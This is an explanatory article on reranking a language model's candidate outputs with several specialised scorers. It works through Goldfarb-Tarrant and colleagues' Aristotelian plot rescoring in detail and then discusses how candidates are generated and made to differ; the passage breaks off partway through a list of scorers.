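# Reranking a generator's candidate outputs with several specialised scoring models

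## What it means to generate many candidates and select by score

Reranking is a way to get better output from a language model, or any system that can give several answers to one request, without changing the system. The model that produces the answers is called the generator, and each alternative output, whole or partial, is a candidate. A scorer is any model or program that gives a candidate a number or a verdict; research papers also call it a discriminator, verifier, judge or rescorer. Rescoring gives candidates new scores during or after generation, and reranking orders them by those scores. The simplest version, best-of-N, samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

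### A small example

Suppose the prompt is "A lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to her dead brother". The generator writes four continuations, and three scorers rate each continuation from 0 to 1, one for relevance to the prompt, one for the order of events and one for the consistency of the characters. The scores in this example are made up.

| Continuation | Relevance | Event order | Character | Average |
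|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. She opens it, learns that he owed money, and rows to the mainland to pay. | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B. She rows to the mainland to pay his debt, then opens the letter and learns of it. | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| C. A storm wrecks a fishing boat and she rescues the crew. | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| D. She opens it, and her brother comes in from the kitchen to ask what it says. | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

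Continuation A has the highest combined score, although it comes first outright on none of the three properties, because each of its rivals scores badly on one of them. The result also depends on weighting the properties equally. If relevance carried a tenth of the weight and the other two shared the rest, the storm would score about 0.84 and the letter about 0.77.

### Where scores come from

Every language model provides one score without extra computation, which is the probability of the text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.005 and a log-probability of about −5.3.

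Log-probability measures how expected a text is, which is a poor guide to how good it is. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) searched for highly probable continuations from GPT-2, then a leading model, and got text that kept repeating the same phrase. Each repetition made the next one more probable. They found that well-formed text generally scores well, but that the highest-scoring longer passages are often generic or repetitive.

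A reward model is a scorer trained on human or machine preferences to predict which output people would prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and trained a model to score the preferred summary higher. The usual assumption is that a person prefers the first of two outputs with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this assumption to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of paired comparisons. An output whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so a reward of 3 can't be interpreted without another reward to compare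 it with.

Reward models can predict human preferences better than log-probability does. On pairs of summaries from a model that Stiennon and colleagues had already trained with human feedback, log-probability agreed with human judges at most half the time, while their reward models agreed 62% of the time.

### What selection can and cannot reach

Coverage, or pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is good. It is the highest success rate any selection rule can reach, because no rule can find a good candidate in a batch that has none. The selection gap is coverage minus the success rate of the selected candidate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the "generation-verification gap", though other papers use that term for the more general idea that models judge better than they produce.

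*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) writes the chance of success as coverage, the chance that a correct candidate exists, times the chance that the scorer picks a correct one if it does. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of being right, coverage after N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and a few extra attempts at those add little. With far more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%, a selection gap of about 55 points.

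Selection also changes the kind of text that comes out, and KL divergence measures how much. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with selection and its probability under the generator alone. For best-of-N, Stiennon and colleagues calculate it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for 8 candidates and 5.2 for 512. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats this formula as an upper bound.

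### Why select instead of retraining

Selecting among outputs, unlike training the generator to write better, works for anyone who can query a model but cannot change it. A user can also add or remove a scorer without changing the rest of the system. Stiennon and colleagues describe best-of-N as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", whereas reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took roughly 320 GPU-days. However, their reward model still needed thousands of hours of human labelling, and best-of-N must generate N outputs for every request.

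A scorer can also read a whole text before judging it, while a generator commits to each word before writing the next. Continuation B in the table has no obvious fault until its second half, and by then the keeper has already paid the debt. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a generator had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so an arithmetic solution that went wrong rarely recovered. This is less true of current models, which often reason at length and catch some errors before they answer, but it still helps to judge a story's ending together with its beginning.

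Another claim is that judging is easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates two versions of it. For facts, recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it unaided. For computation, checking a solution, such as a finished sudoku, can take much less work than finding one. Similarly, human annotators often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for collecting comparisons.

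Some evidence comes from fiction, where no answer key exists. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write N stories for a prompt, compare every pair of their own stories and keep the one with the most wins. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the chosen story with single draws. The chosen story won more than half the time from N = 2 upwards, and its advantage grew with N and was larger for Qwen3-8B. Since a language model also did the final judging, part of the advantage could come from preferences the models share.

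In mathematics, human annotators can determine whether each step of a solution is correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check their own solutions to hard open-ended problems, step by step. Except on a few problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right as often as the generator, so only the margin above that is evidence of checking skill.

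The assumption fails in at least two situations. One is when many answers are acceptable, because a generator needs to find only one, while a scorer has to judge every borderline case correctly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from graph theory. Anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one an extra link, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ is much harder. Story prompts also have many acceptable answers.

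Selecting by score also fails where nobody has written down the standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy once a specification exists, but that someone has to write it from scratch, and the scorer will miss whatever the specification leaves out. Somebody has to decide what "consistent character" means before a model can score it. If the definition omits a character's way of speaking, the scorer will pass stories in which everyone talks alike.

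### Specialised and redundant ensembles

Systems with several scorers usually combine them into one number, and that number can mean quite different things.

In a specialised ensemble each scorer judges a different property, as in the lighthouse table. Averaging lets strength in one property offset weakness in another, so continuation C makes up for some of its irrelevance with good order and steady characters. The weights therefore express a preference about what matters. Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, give an example from outside fiction. Their program plays a game in which two players, each with a partial view of a board of dots, must agree on one dot that both can see. It rescores candidate remarks by multiplying three probabilities, each raised to a chosen weight. The probabilities cover which dots are worth mentioning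 now, how natural the wording is, and whether the partner could tell which dots the remark describes. More weight on the last favours clarity, with some loss of relevance.

In a redundant ensemble, all the scorers estimate the same quantity, such as whether a solution is correct, so averaging their scores reduces noise. If the scorers' errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, the error of the average of m scorers has standard deviation s/√m, so averaging nine scorers cuts it to a third. If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation never falls below s√ρ, however many scorers are added. At a correlation of 0.5, that floor is 71% of s.

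The remaining errors are shared errors, which several scorers make on the same candidate, and they can be common. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fool at least six of eight language-model judges.

Scorers for relevance and event order can disagree about continuation C and both be right, whereas if two estimates of correctness disagree, at least one is wrong. A specialised ensemble also has only one scorer for each property. If the character scorer fails to detect that the brother is dead when scoring continuation D, the other two scorers will not correct it, since neither assesses character. A designer who wants to cover several properties and also correct individual scorers' errors needs several scorers for each property, which takes more computation.

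### From N-best lists to verifier panels

Speech recognition used this method long before large language models existed. A recogniser passed its N most plausible transcriptions, called the N-best list, to a second program that used more linguistic knowledge to choose among them. In *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists*, Rayner, Carter and colleagues took ten transcriptions of each of 1,001 spoken queries about air travel from a December 1993 evaluation. They scored every transcription with a specialised ensemble, a weighted sum of nine "knowledge sources" that included the recogniser's own score, the word sequences in the transcription and whether a grammar could parse it.

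The recogniser's first choice was wrong for 33.7% of sentences, and reranking reduced this to 29.9%. A perfect chooser would still have been wrong for 15.8%, because the lists for those sentences didn't contain the right transcription. In current terms, coverage was 84.2% and the selection gap after reranking was 14.1 points. The recogniser fed a speech-translation system, for which small variations in wording often do no harm. When those variations counted as correct, reranking cut errors more, from 28.8% to 22.8%. Machine translation programs later reranked their own N-best lists. Voice assistants still use the method. *Server-side Rescoring of Spoken Entity-centric Knowledge Queries for Virtual Assistants* (2023) uses larger language models on a server to reorder the list that a device produces.

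Story generation took up the idea in 2018. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, trained four scorers, for repetition, contradiction or restatement, relevance, and word choice. They added these to the generator's log-probability:

f(x, y) = log P(y | x) + Σ λₖ sₖ(x, y)

Here x is the context, y is the continuation, sₖ is the score from discriminator k, and λₖ is its learned weight. On passages from novels, crowd workers preferred the result in 47% of comparisons and the base generator's text in 32%. Two years later, *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) applied five scorers to story plots.

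Also in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used a single learned preference instead of a list of named properties, and ran best-of-N with their reward models on up to 512 summaries. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to choose among 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem, which improved accuracy about as much as using a generator 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates. This was an early case of overoptimisation, in which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score stops improving true quality or lowers it.

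By 2024 the scorer was the bottleneck in mathematics. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that repeated sampling raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, to almost 100%, while the accuracy of selection by voting or reward models levelled off before the hundredth sample. One response was to use more scorers. In 2025 Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled 33 reward models and language-model judges. The ensemble was redundant, since every scorer estimated whether an answer was correct, but quality was very uneven, and on some tasks the scorers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. Weights fitted to the true answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Those answers are not available in ordinary use, so most of their effort went into estimating each scorer's reliability without them.

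## A complete example: rescoring story plots for event order, character and relevance

In *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Ralph Weischedel and Nanyun Peng describe a system that applies five scorers to story plots. They knew of no earlier work that scored plots. Their system shows how the parts of a specialised ensemble fit together, but it is a poor guide to what reranking can achieve today, because its generators had only about 400 million parameters each and even stories that its judges clearly preferred can contradict themselves.

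Language models of the time wrote fluent sentences that did not form a coherent story. To fix this, the team turned to Aristotle's *Poetics*, which ranks the choice and arrangement of events as the most important element of a good story, followed in order by character, relevant content and diction. The team built scorers for the first three and left diction to the language model, which was already good at it.

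### From prompt to plot to story

The system writes in two stages, each with its own fine-tuned copy of BART, a language model that turns one text into another. The first copy reads the prompt x and writes a plot z. The second reads the prompt and the plot and writes the story y. The probability of a plot and a story together is

p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

and the scorers affect only the first factor, the choice of plot.

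The training data came from WritingPrompts, a collection of about 303,000 pairs of prompts and stories from Reddit. The collection didn't include plot summaries, so the team used software to extract plots from the stories. One tool identified each verb and who did what to whom. Another identified words that referred to the same person or thing, so the team could replace them with a label such as "ent 0" (entity 0). A last step removed minor details.

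Take the earlier prompt, "A lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to her dead brother", and suppose that somebody answers it with a three-sentence story in which the keeper pays her brother's debt. In simplified form, the plot might be:

1. ent 0 found the letter; ent 0 opened the letter
2. ent 0 rowed to the mainland; ent 0 met ent 1
3. ent 0 paid ent 1; ent 0 burned the letter

Entity 0 is the keeper and entity 1 is a moneylender. Real plots are much longer. Those from human stories in the test set averaged 371 tokens.

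The scorers evaluate only plots, not finished stories. The team reasoned that a plot settles a story's events, characters and content, and a language model can then fill in the description. Plots are also easier to score. The keeper's arrival on the mainland and her payment are almost adjacent in the plot, but several paragraphs might separate them in a finished story. A program can also make a faulty plot by moving a few labels, whereas doing the same to prose would often break the grammar and reveal the fault. However, no scorer checks the finished story, so a better plot helps the reader only if the second model follows it.

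### Five scorers and their faulty examples

Each scorer is a classifier that tells genuine plots from faulty ones. The genuine examples are plots from human stories. The faulty ones are human plots too, but with one kind of damage or with the wrong prompt. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to "genuine":

aⱼ(x, z) = pⱼ(genuine | x, z)

The faulty examples largely determine which property a scorer measures. The table shows all five methods applied to the lighthouse plot, mostly with names instead of entity numbers.

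| Scorer | How the program makes a faulty example | Lighthouse version |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-sentence order | Shuffles whole sentences | She pays the moneylender and burns the letter. She finds the letter and opens it. She rows to the mainland and meets the moneylender. |
| Intra-sentence order | Shuffles the events within each sentence | She opens the letter, then finds it. She meets the moneylender, then rows to the mainland. She burns the letter, then pays the moneylender. |
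| Verb order | Shuffles only the verbs within each sentence | In the third sentence, she burns the moneylender and pays the letter. |
| Character | Replaces the next entity with a random one | After "ent 0 paid" comes ent 3, a stranger, instead of ent 1. |
| Relevance | Takes a plot from another prompt | Aliens land and a general surrenders. |

Shuffling whole sentences comes closest to teaching cause and effect, because some events usually follow others, as when people pay a debt after they learn of it. But this pattern is hard to learn because the evidence is scattered over the whole plot. Shuffling within a sentence gives a clearer pattern over a shorter distance, but teaches nothing about the order of events in different sentences. Shuffling only the verbs should teach both their order and which verbs suit which context. However, the shuffled verbs can be too easy to spot, since a phrase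 like "rowed the moneylender" is odd on grammatical grounds alone.

These methods can also teach the classifier to treat a harmless change as a fault. In the lighthouse plot, the intra-sentence shuffle changes the third sentence so that the keeper burns the letter before she pays the moneylender, which makes just as much sense as the original order.

The character scorer is given a plot up to a randomly chosen entity and trained to distinguish the true entity from a random one. After "ent 0 paid", the moneylender, who has just appeared, is more likely to be the recipient than a stranger. From many such examples, the scorer should learn when an existing character returns, which one it is, and when a new one enters. It covers only who appears at which point, not whether a character is supposed to be dead, as the keeper's brother is, or acts in keeping with their personality.

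The team adapted its relevance scorer from a method by Holtzman and colleagues, who had trained a scorer to distinguish a passage's true continuation from a random one. Matching a plot to a prompt is harder because a plot is less closely connected to its prompt than a continuation is to its passage. The ensemble is mainly specialised because relevance, character and event order are different properties, although the three event scorers overlap.

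### How accurate the scorers were

A training task for a scorer can be too easy or too hard. If a simple program can spot the faulty plots from short runs of words, the damage has probably left superficial traces, and a scorer that relies on them won't help much in choosing a plot. If every model does badly on the task, the scorer is unlikely to help either. The team therefore tried three classifiers on each task: XGBoost, a decision-tree method given only runs of one to four words; a convolutional neural network; and RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model.

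| Scorer | XGBoost | Convolutional network | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 55.2% | 56.0% | 89.3% |
| Character | 64.1% | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| Inter-sentence order | 55.4% | 53.0% | 96.6% |
| Intra-sentence order | 58.5% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| Verb order | 76.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Short runs of words barely helped with relevance or sentence order, but they gave 76.1% accuracy on shuffled verbs, which supports the suspicion that some of those faults were easy to detect. RoBERTa did best on every task, and the final system uses it for all five scorers.

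A model can detect shuffled text accurately without being able to judge order. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa-large to tell newspaper articles from copies with shuffled sentences. It reached 97.8% accuracy after ten minutes of training, and they argue that it had most likely learned the marks of shuffling. They also tested a version of GPT-2 that had not been trained on shuffled text, varying how many sentences were moved together as a block. Its average accuracy fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five. On Reddit stories it fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, close to guessing, while human readers of newspaper articles never dropped below 93%. A model can therefore detect scrambled sentences but miss a misplaced paragraph, which is closer to the mistakes a story generator might make.

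The plot notation may also reveal whether a plot has been shuffled. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) print an example plot in *story gen BART*, the notes to their code, with entities numbered from 0 to 7 in order of first appearance. Shuffling its sentences would put the numbers out of order, and a classifier could detect that without learning anything about events. Another of the team's examples is numbered less regularly, so it is unclear how much a scorer could gain from this.

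### Combining the scores

The scorers don't wait for a finished plot. At each step the generator proposes several possible next tokens, and the scorers read the prompt and the plot so far with each token added. The candidates are therefore unfinished plots that differ in their latest token. The paper gives the combined objective, in slightly simplified notation, as

f(x, z) = −Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | earlier tokens, x) + Σⱼ λⱼ aⱼ(x, z)

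where λⱼ is the weight of scorer j. The signs in this formula conflict. A scorer's output rises as a plot looks more genuine, but negative log-probability rises as a plot becomes less likely. With positive weights, choosing the highest f would favour improbable text, and choosing the lowest would favour plots that the scorers reject. The code avoids the conflict. As Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explain in their notes, it adds the weighted scores to the ordinary log-probabilities, so the rule in use is

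f(x, z) = log p(z | x) + Σⱼ λⱼ aⱼ(x, z)

and higher is better. The 2018 objective had the same form.

Suppose the generator has written the lighthouse plot as far as "ent 0 paid". It gives the stranger a probability of 0.5 and the moneylender 0.3, or log-probabilities of about −0.7 and −1.2. The character scorer gives the stranger 0.2 and the moneylender 0.9, and the other scorers score them equally. If the character scorer has a weight of 1, the stranger's total is −0.5 and the moneylender's is −0.3, so the moneylender ranks first. If the weight is 0.5, the stranger stays ahead.

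The team learned the weights from 10,000 held-out examples by comparing human plots with generated ones. If z is the human plot for a prompt and ẑ is the generated plot, the loss is

L(λ) = Σ Σᵢ max(0, f(x, ẑ up to token i) − f(x, z up to token i))

where the first sum runs over the examples and the second over positions in the plot. This is a margin ranking loss with a margin of zero. If the human plot's opening scores −40 and the generated one's scores −38, the loss at that position is 2, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the human plot scores higher, the loss is zero and the weights stay as they are. One long plot can produce several hundred updates.

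This loss trains the system to rank human plots above generated ones. In use, though, the system has to choose between two generated plots, and the loss doesn't include readers' judgments of which is better.

The team compared sets of scorers by their ranking accuracy. The paper defines this as the number of samples in which the generated plot has a higher probability than the human one, yet treats higher values as better. The definition looks reversed, because the loss penalises that outcome. The measure is more plausibly the share of samples in which the human plot scores higher.

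| Scorers in use | Ranking accuracy | Entities per plot |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.43 | 7.15 |
| All but intra-sentence order | 0.35 | 8.78 |
| Inter-sentence order only | 0.37 | 8.87 |
| Intra-sentence order only | 0.16 | 6.58 |
| Verb order only | 0.15 | 8.89 |
| Character only | 0.17 | 9.18 |
| Relevance only | 0.17 | 8.89 |

On the more plausible reading, the full ensemble ranked the human plot first only 43% of the time. All five scorers together did better than any one of them, and the team concluded that each way of damaging event order supplied separate useful information. However, the inter-sentence scorer alone did slightly better, at 0.37, than the set of four that included it, at 0.35. The intra-sentence scorer had the highest accuracy on damaged plots but one of the lowest ranking accuracies when used alone, yet adding it to the other four raised their ranking accuracy to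 0.43. A scorer's accuracy on its own task was therefore a poor guide to its value in the ensemble.

### What the judges preferred

The team compared five systems. Two were earlier story generators from other groups. The other three used BART, one with no plot, one with a plot but no scorers, and one with a rescored plot. The last two differ only in whether they use the scorers, so comparing them is the best test of rescoring.

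Many of Reddit's writing prompts are similar, with alien invasions a common subject. The team removed 72% of the test prompts so that the systems wouldn't benefit from near-copies of prompts they had trained on, then drew 110 of the rest at random. The team cut each story to 250 words, and three paid workers judged each set of stories. Every task included a true-or-false question about the prompt, such as whether the protagonist was a child. The team discarded and replaced the roughly 15% of responses that failed this check.

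In the first experiment, workers read the output of all five systems and rated each story from 1 to 5 for relevance and overall quality. The two earlier generators did very badly. Among the BART systems, rescored plots averaged highest for relevance and BART without a plot averaged highest for quality, but the differences were too small to be reliable. The team labelled this result "Inconclusive!" in its slides. It had expected ratings to distinguish poorly between systems, since people tend to choose the middle of a scale and reading five long stories at once is tiring.

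In the second experiment, workers chose between two stories, one from the rescored system and one from either of the other BART systems. The majority of three judges decided each comparison. Judges preferred the rescored system's stories to those from both other systems on relevance and on overall quality, and all four results were significant at the 5% level. Both experiments used the same kind of stories, so the advantage was large enough to detect in direct comparison but not in the ratings.

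Judges also reported how confident they were. They preferred the rescored system on every prompt where they were most confident about quality, and on all but one where they were most confident about relevance. Even so, one of those winning stories, written for a prompt announcing that Earth had gained a new season, contradicts itself by following "The sun, shining bright" immediately with "There was no sun". All three systems failed on prompts about how a story is told, such as a request for a protagonist who might be either a hero or a villain. Judges were least certain about relevance on prompts of this kind, and the results there looked random.

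Automatic measures did not show the improvement. Using a plot roughly halved the repetition of three-word phrases within a story, from 0.22 to 0.11 on the paper's measure, but rescoring the plot left it at 0.12. The proportion of varied verbs fell slightly, from 76.4% to 74.8%. These measures are crude, however, because one of the earlier generators scored highest for vocabulary and verb variety even though its text was sometimes nonsense.

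### Weak points

Rescoring made plots shorter and reduced the number of characters and other entities, which moved them further from human plots on both counts.

| Plots | Average tokens | Entities | Vocabulary ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no scorers | 199 | 8.25 | 1.52 |
| Generated and rescored | 168 | 7.49 | 1.81 |
| Human | 371 | 9.26 | 3.59 |

The team thought the plots probably lost entities because they were shorter. The comparison of scorer sets suggests that the loss came from the intra-sentence scorer. Adding it to the other four scorers reduced the count from 8.78 entities per plot to 7.15, and using it alone gave the lowest count of all.

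The paper presents the rise in vocabulary ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) as an improvement, but shorter plots could account for nearly all of it. If the figures are percentages over the 1,000 test plots taken together, the unscored and rescored sets both used about 3,000 different words, and the ratio rose because the rescored set had fewer words in total.

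The second generator also followed the rescored plots a little less closely. Stories incorporated 75.5% of the words in ordinary plots and 72.4% of those in rescored ones, by a measure that takes word order into account. The team suggested that rescoring would have a larger advantage with a story model that followed its plot more closely.

The human study doesn't show which scorers helped, because judges only compared stories made with all five scorers against stories made with none. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left the interactions between scorers for later work, citing the cost of having people read long stories. The 250-word limit also meant that judges saw only the openings of longer stories, where a scorer for the order of distant events makes the least difference. The researchers released 95 stories from the human evaluation, although the paper reports 110.

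Another difficulty is that the relevance scorer was trained on complete plots but has to score unfinished ones, some only a few events long. Holtzman and colleagues had trained most of their scorers on unfinished text to avoid this mismatch.

More generally, all five scorers may misjudge a generator's own errors, though this is an inference that the team did not test. The scorers' training examples, good and bad, came from human plots, so the accuracy figures describe how well they detect damage to human work. A generator seldom produces a good plot with its sentences in random order. It is more likely to repeat itself or to leave out the event that would explain the next one, and none of the five kinds of faulty example represents either mistake. In the paper's sample of a rescored plot, stars begin to grow, then grow, then begin to fade, then fade. The plot is repetitive, but its order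 is sensible, so an order scorer is unlikely to give it a low score.

Later work by Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), who included two members of the team, supports the concern. Their paper, *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, argued that human stories damaged by simple automatic rules, such as swapping in random sentences, are too unnatural to represent language models' failures. They instead damaged the plot, had a generator write a story from it, and kept the faulty stories that were hardest for a classifier to recognise. Evaluators trained on these examples agreed with human judgements better than those trained on directly damaged text. These evaluators graded finished stories, so the result may not carry over fully to scorers that guide a plot as it develops.

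Better agreement with human scores doesn't guarantee better stories. In *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking*, Deering and Penn (2025) had Llama 2, a language model from 2023, write several versions of each passage in a story, then used a scorer to choose among sequences of these versions. They compared three scorers. One used the model's probability of answering "yes" to questions about the passage, one asked the model for ratings from 1 to 5, and one was a model fine-tuned on human ratings of stories. On most criteria, the fine-tuned scorer matched human ratings in its test data better than an earlier model had. But when 64 people read stories chosen by each method, their ratings for coherence, relevance and empathy showed no significant differences, and the fine-tuned scorer's stories came last when readers ranked them by which they would buy. The study didn't include stories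 written without reranking, so it can't show whether any of the scorers helped.

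## Generating the candidates: how many, how varied, and when to score them

When every candidate has the same independent chance p of being good, the formula given earlier applies:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05, coverage is 56% for 16 candidates and 96% for 64. By this formula, a generator that fails 19 times in 20 will usually produce a success within a few dozen attempts, but selecting it requires a reliable scorer.

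### Why more candidates add less than the formula predicts

In practice, the success rate p differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a generator succeeds 10% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but its coverage is much lower than if it succeeded 5% of the time on every prompt.

| Candidates | Every prompt at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
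|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 16 | 56% | 41% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using an average p in the formula always overstates coverage when problems vary in difficulty. This is why the Llama model described earlier fell so far short of its predicted coverage.

Hard prompts also change how fast coverage grows. If every prompt had p = 0.05, every 14 more candidates would halve the share of unsolved prompts. Under a common statistical model of varying difficulty, that share shrinks as N^(−α), where α is smaller when more prompts are very hard. Halving the share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many candidates, or four times as many if α is 0.5. *Large Language Monkeys* fitted a related power law to measured coverage, though the fit was poor on one set of formal proofs.

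Separate draws from one model on the same prompt are independent. Bay and Yearick checked this with five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, and a problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. The candidates are still redundant, because a generator puts most of its probability on a few answers. The 256 attempts at a typical problem had only as much variety as about 13 equally common answers.

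Generated stories repeat each other's ideas, though rarely their exact wording. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Ten continuations of the lighthouse prompt could likewise share one plot and differ only in wording, in which case a scorer for event order would have no basis for ranking them.

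Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported heavy repetition within and between more than 70 models on open-ended questions. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, added a comparison with people, using 23 models and 13 languages. Two answers from the same model averaged 0.857 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two people. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that model answers expressing different ideas still score 0.70 to 0.72 on this measure because they address the same prompt, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that two models had the same idea. The difference between 0.857 and 0.750 is more useful for generating candidates, since it suggests that a second generator adds more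 variety than further draws from the first.

### Making the candidates differ

**Temperature** controls how strongly a generator favours likely tokens. The generator divides its raw score for each possible next token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied and eventually incoherent.

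Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2 on four small Qwen3 models and five reasoning benchmarks. Compared with drawing 1,024 candidates at one temperature, combining the candidates from all temperatures raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points, but used about 12 times as many candidates. To see whether the extra candidates alone explained the gain, they drew 13,312 at a single temperature for one model on one mathematics contest. Coverage was no higher than with 1,024 once they excluded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, whereas spreading the draws over temperatures added 6.7 points.

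Some of the differences between temperatures could still be luck. In Wu and colleagues' case study, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run with no successes would happen about 13% of the time. They also found that temperature made little difference to coverage when N was small, so someone drawing ten candidates is unlikely to gain much from tuning it.

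**Varied prompts** can help more if the variation is relevant to the task. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems. With one fixed prompt, coverage was 82.1%. Adding different problem-solving instructions raised it to 89.9%, while giving the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", raised it only to 82.6%. In related tests, ideas about the specific problem helped most, while unrelated ideas and exact repetition of the question didn't help.

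It is harder to tell whether a new prompt yields new ideas in open-ended writing. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers varied more in meaning on most of their measures, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that was not statistically reliable. They did not test whether the answers were still good.

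**Several generators** help when they fail on different prompts. Iyengar shows that moving part of a budget to a second model raises coverage only if that model does better on the problems the first still fails, so average skill is the wrong thing to compare. Two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, mostly struggled with the same mathematics problems, and their solve rates had a correlation of 0.80. A weak model can still contribute. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) estimated the accuracy of majority voting with unlimited samples on a 2025 mathematics contest. One model reached 90.0%, another reached 73.0%, and a weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%.

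**Coordinated sampling** spreads out the candidates from one model without changing what the model tends to write. All possible outputs can be laid along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks N random points on the line. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead spaces the points evenly and shifts them all by one random amount. If the good outputs fill one unbroken quarter of the line, four evenly spaced points always hit it, while four random points hit it 68% of the time. Good outputs are usually more scattered than that, but on four reasoning benchmarks the method needed 25–47% fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same coverage. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is good, can never exceed N times p, where p is the chance that a single candidate is good. With p = 0.05, 16 coordinated candidates could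 reach at most 80%, compared with 56% for independent ones. The method requires control over how the model samples its tokens.

### Scoring during the search

A designer must also decide whether the generator writes a word, a passage or the whole output before a scorer chooses among the candidates. With smaller units, the scorer can catch a fault before the generator builds on it, but it must be able to judge unfinished text.

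In 2018, Holtzman and colleagues scored candidates after every word. Their generator took five sentences from a novel or a hotel review and wrote the next five. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the generator was a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that was prone to repetition.

Their four discriminators worked in different ways:

- The repetition scorer measured how closely each word resembled the words shortly before it. It learned to rank human text above the generator's, so it tolerated an ordinary amount of repetition.
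- The contradiction scorer compared each completed sentence with every earlier one. It penalised a sentence that contradicted an earlier one or merely followed from it.
- The relevance scorer learned from true and random continuations, as described earlier.
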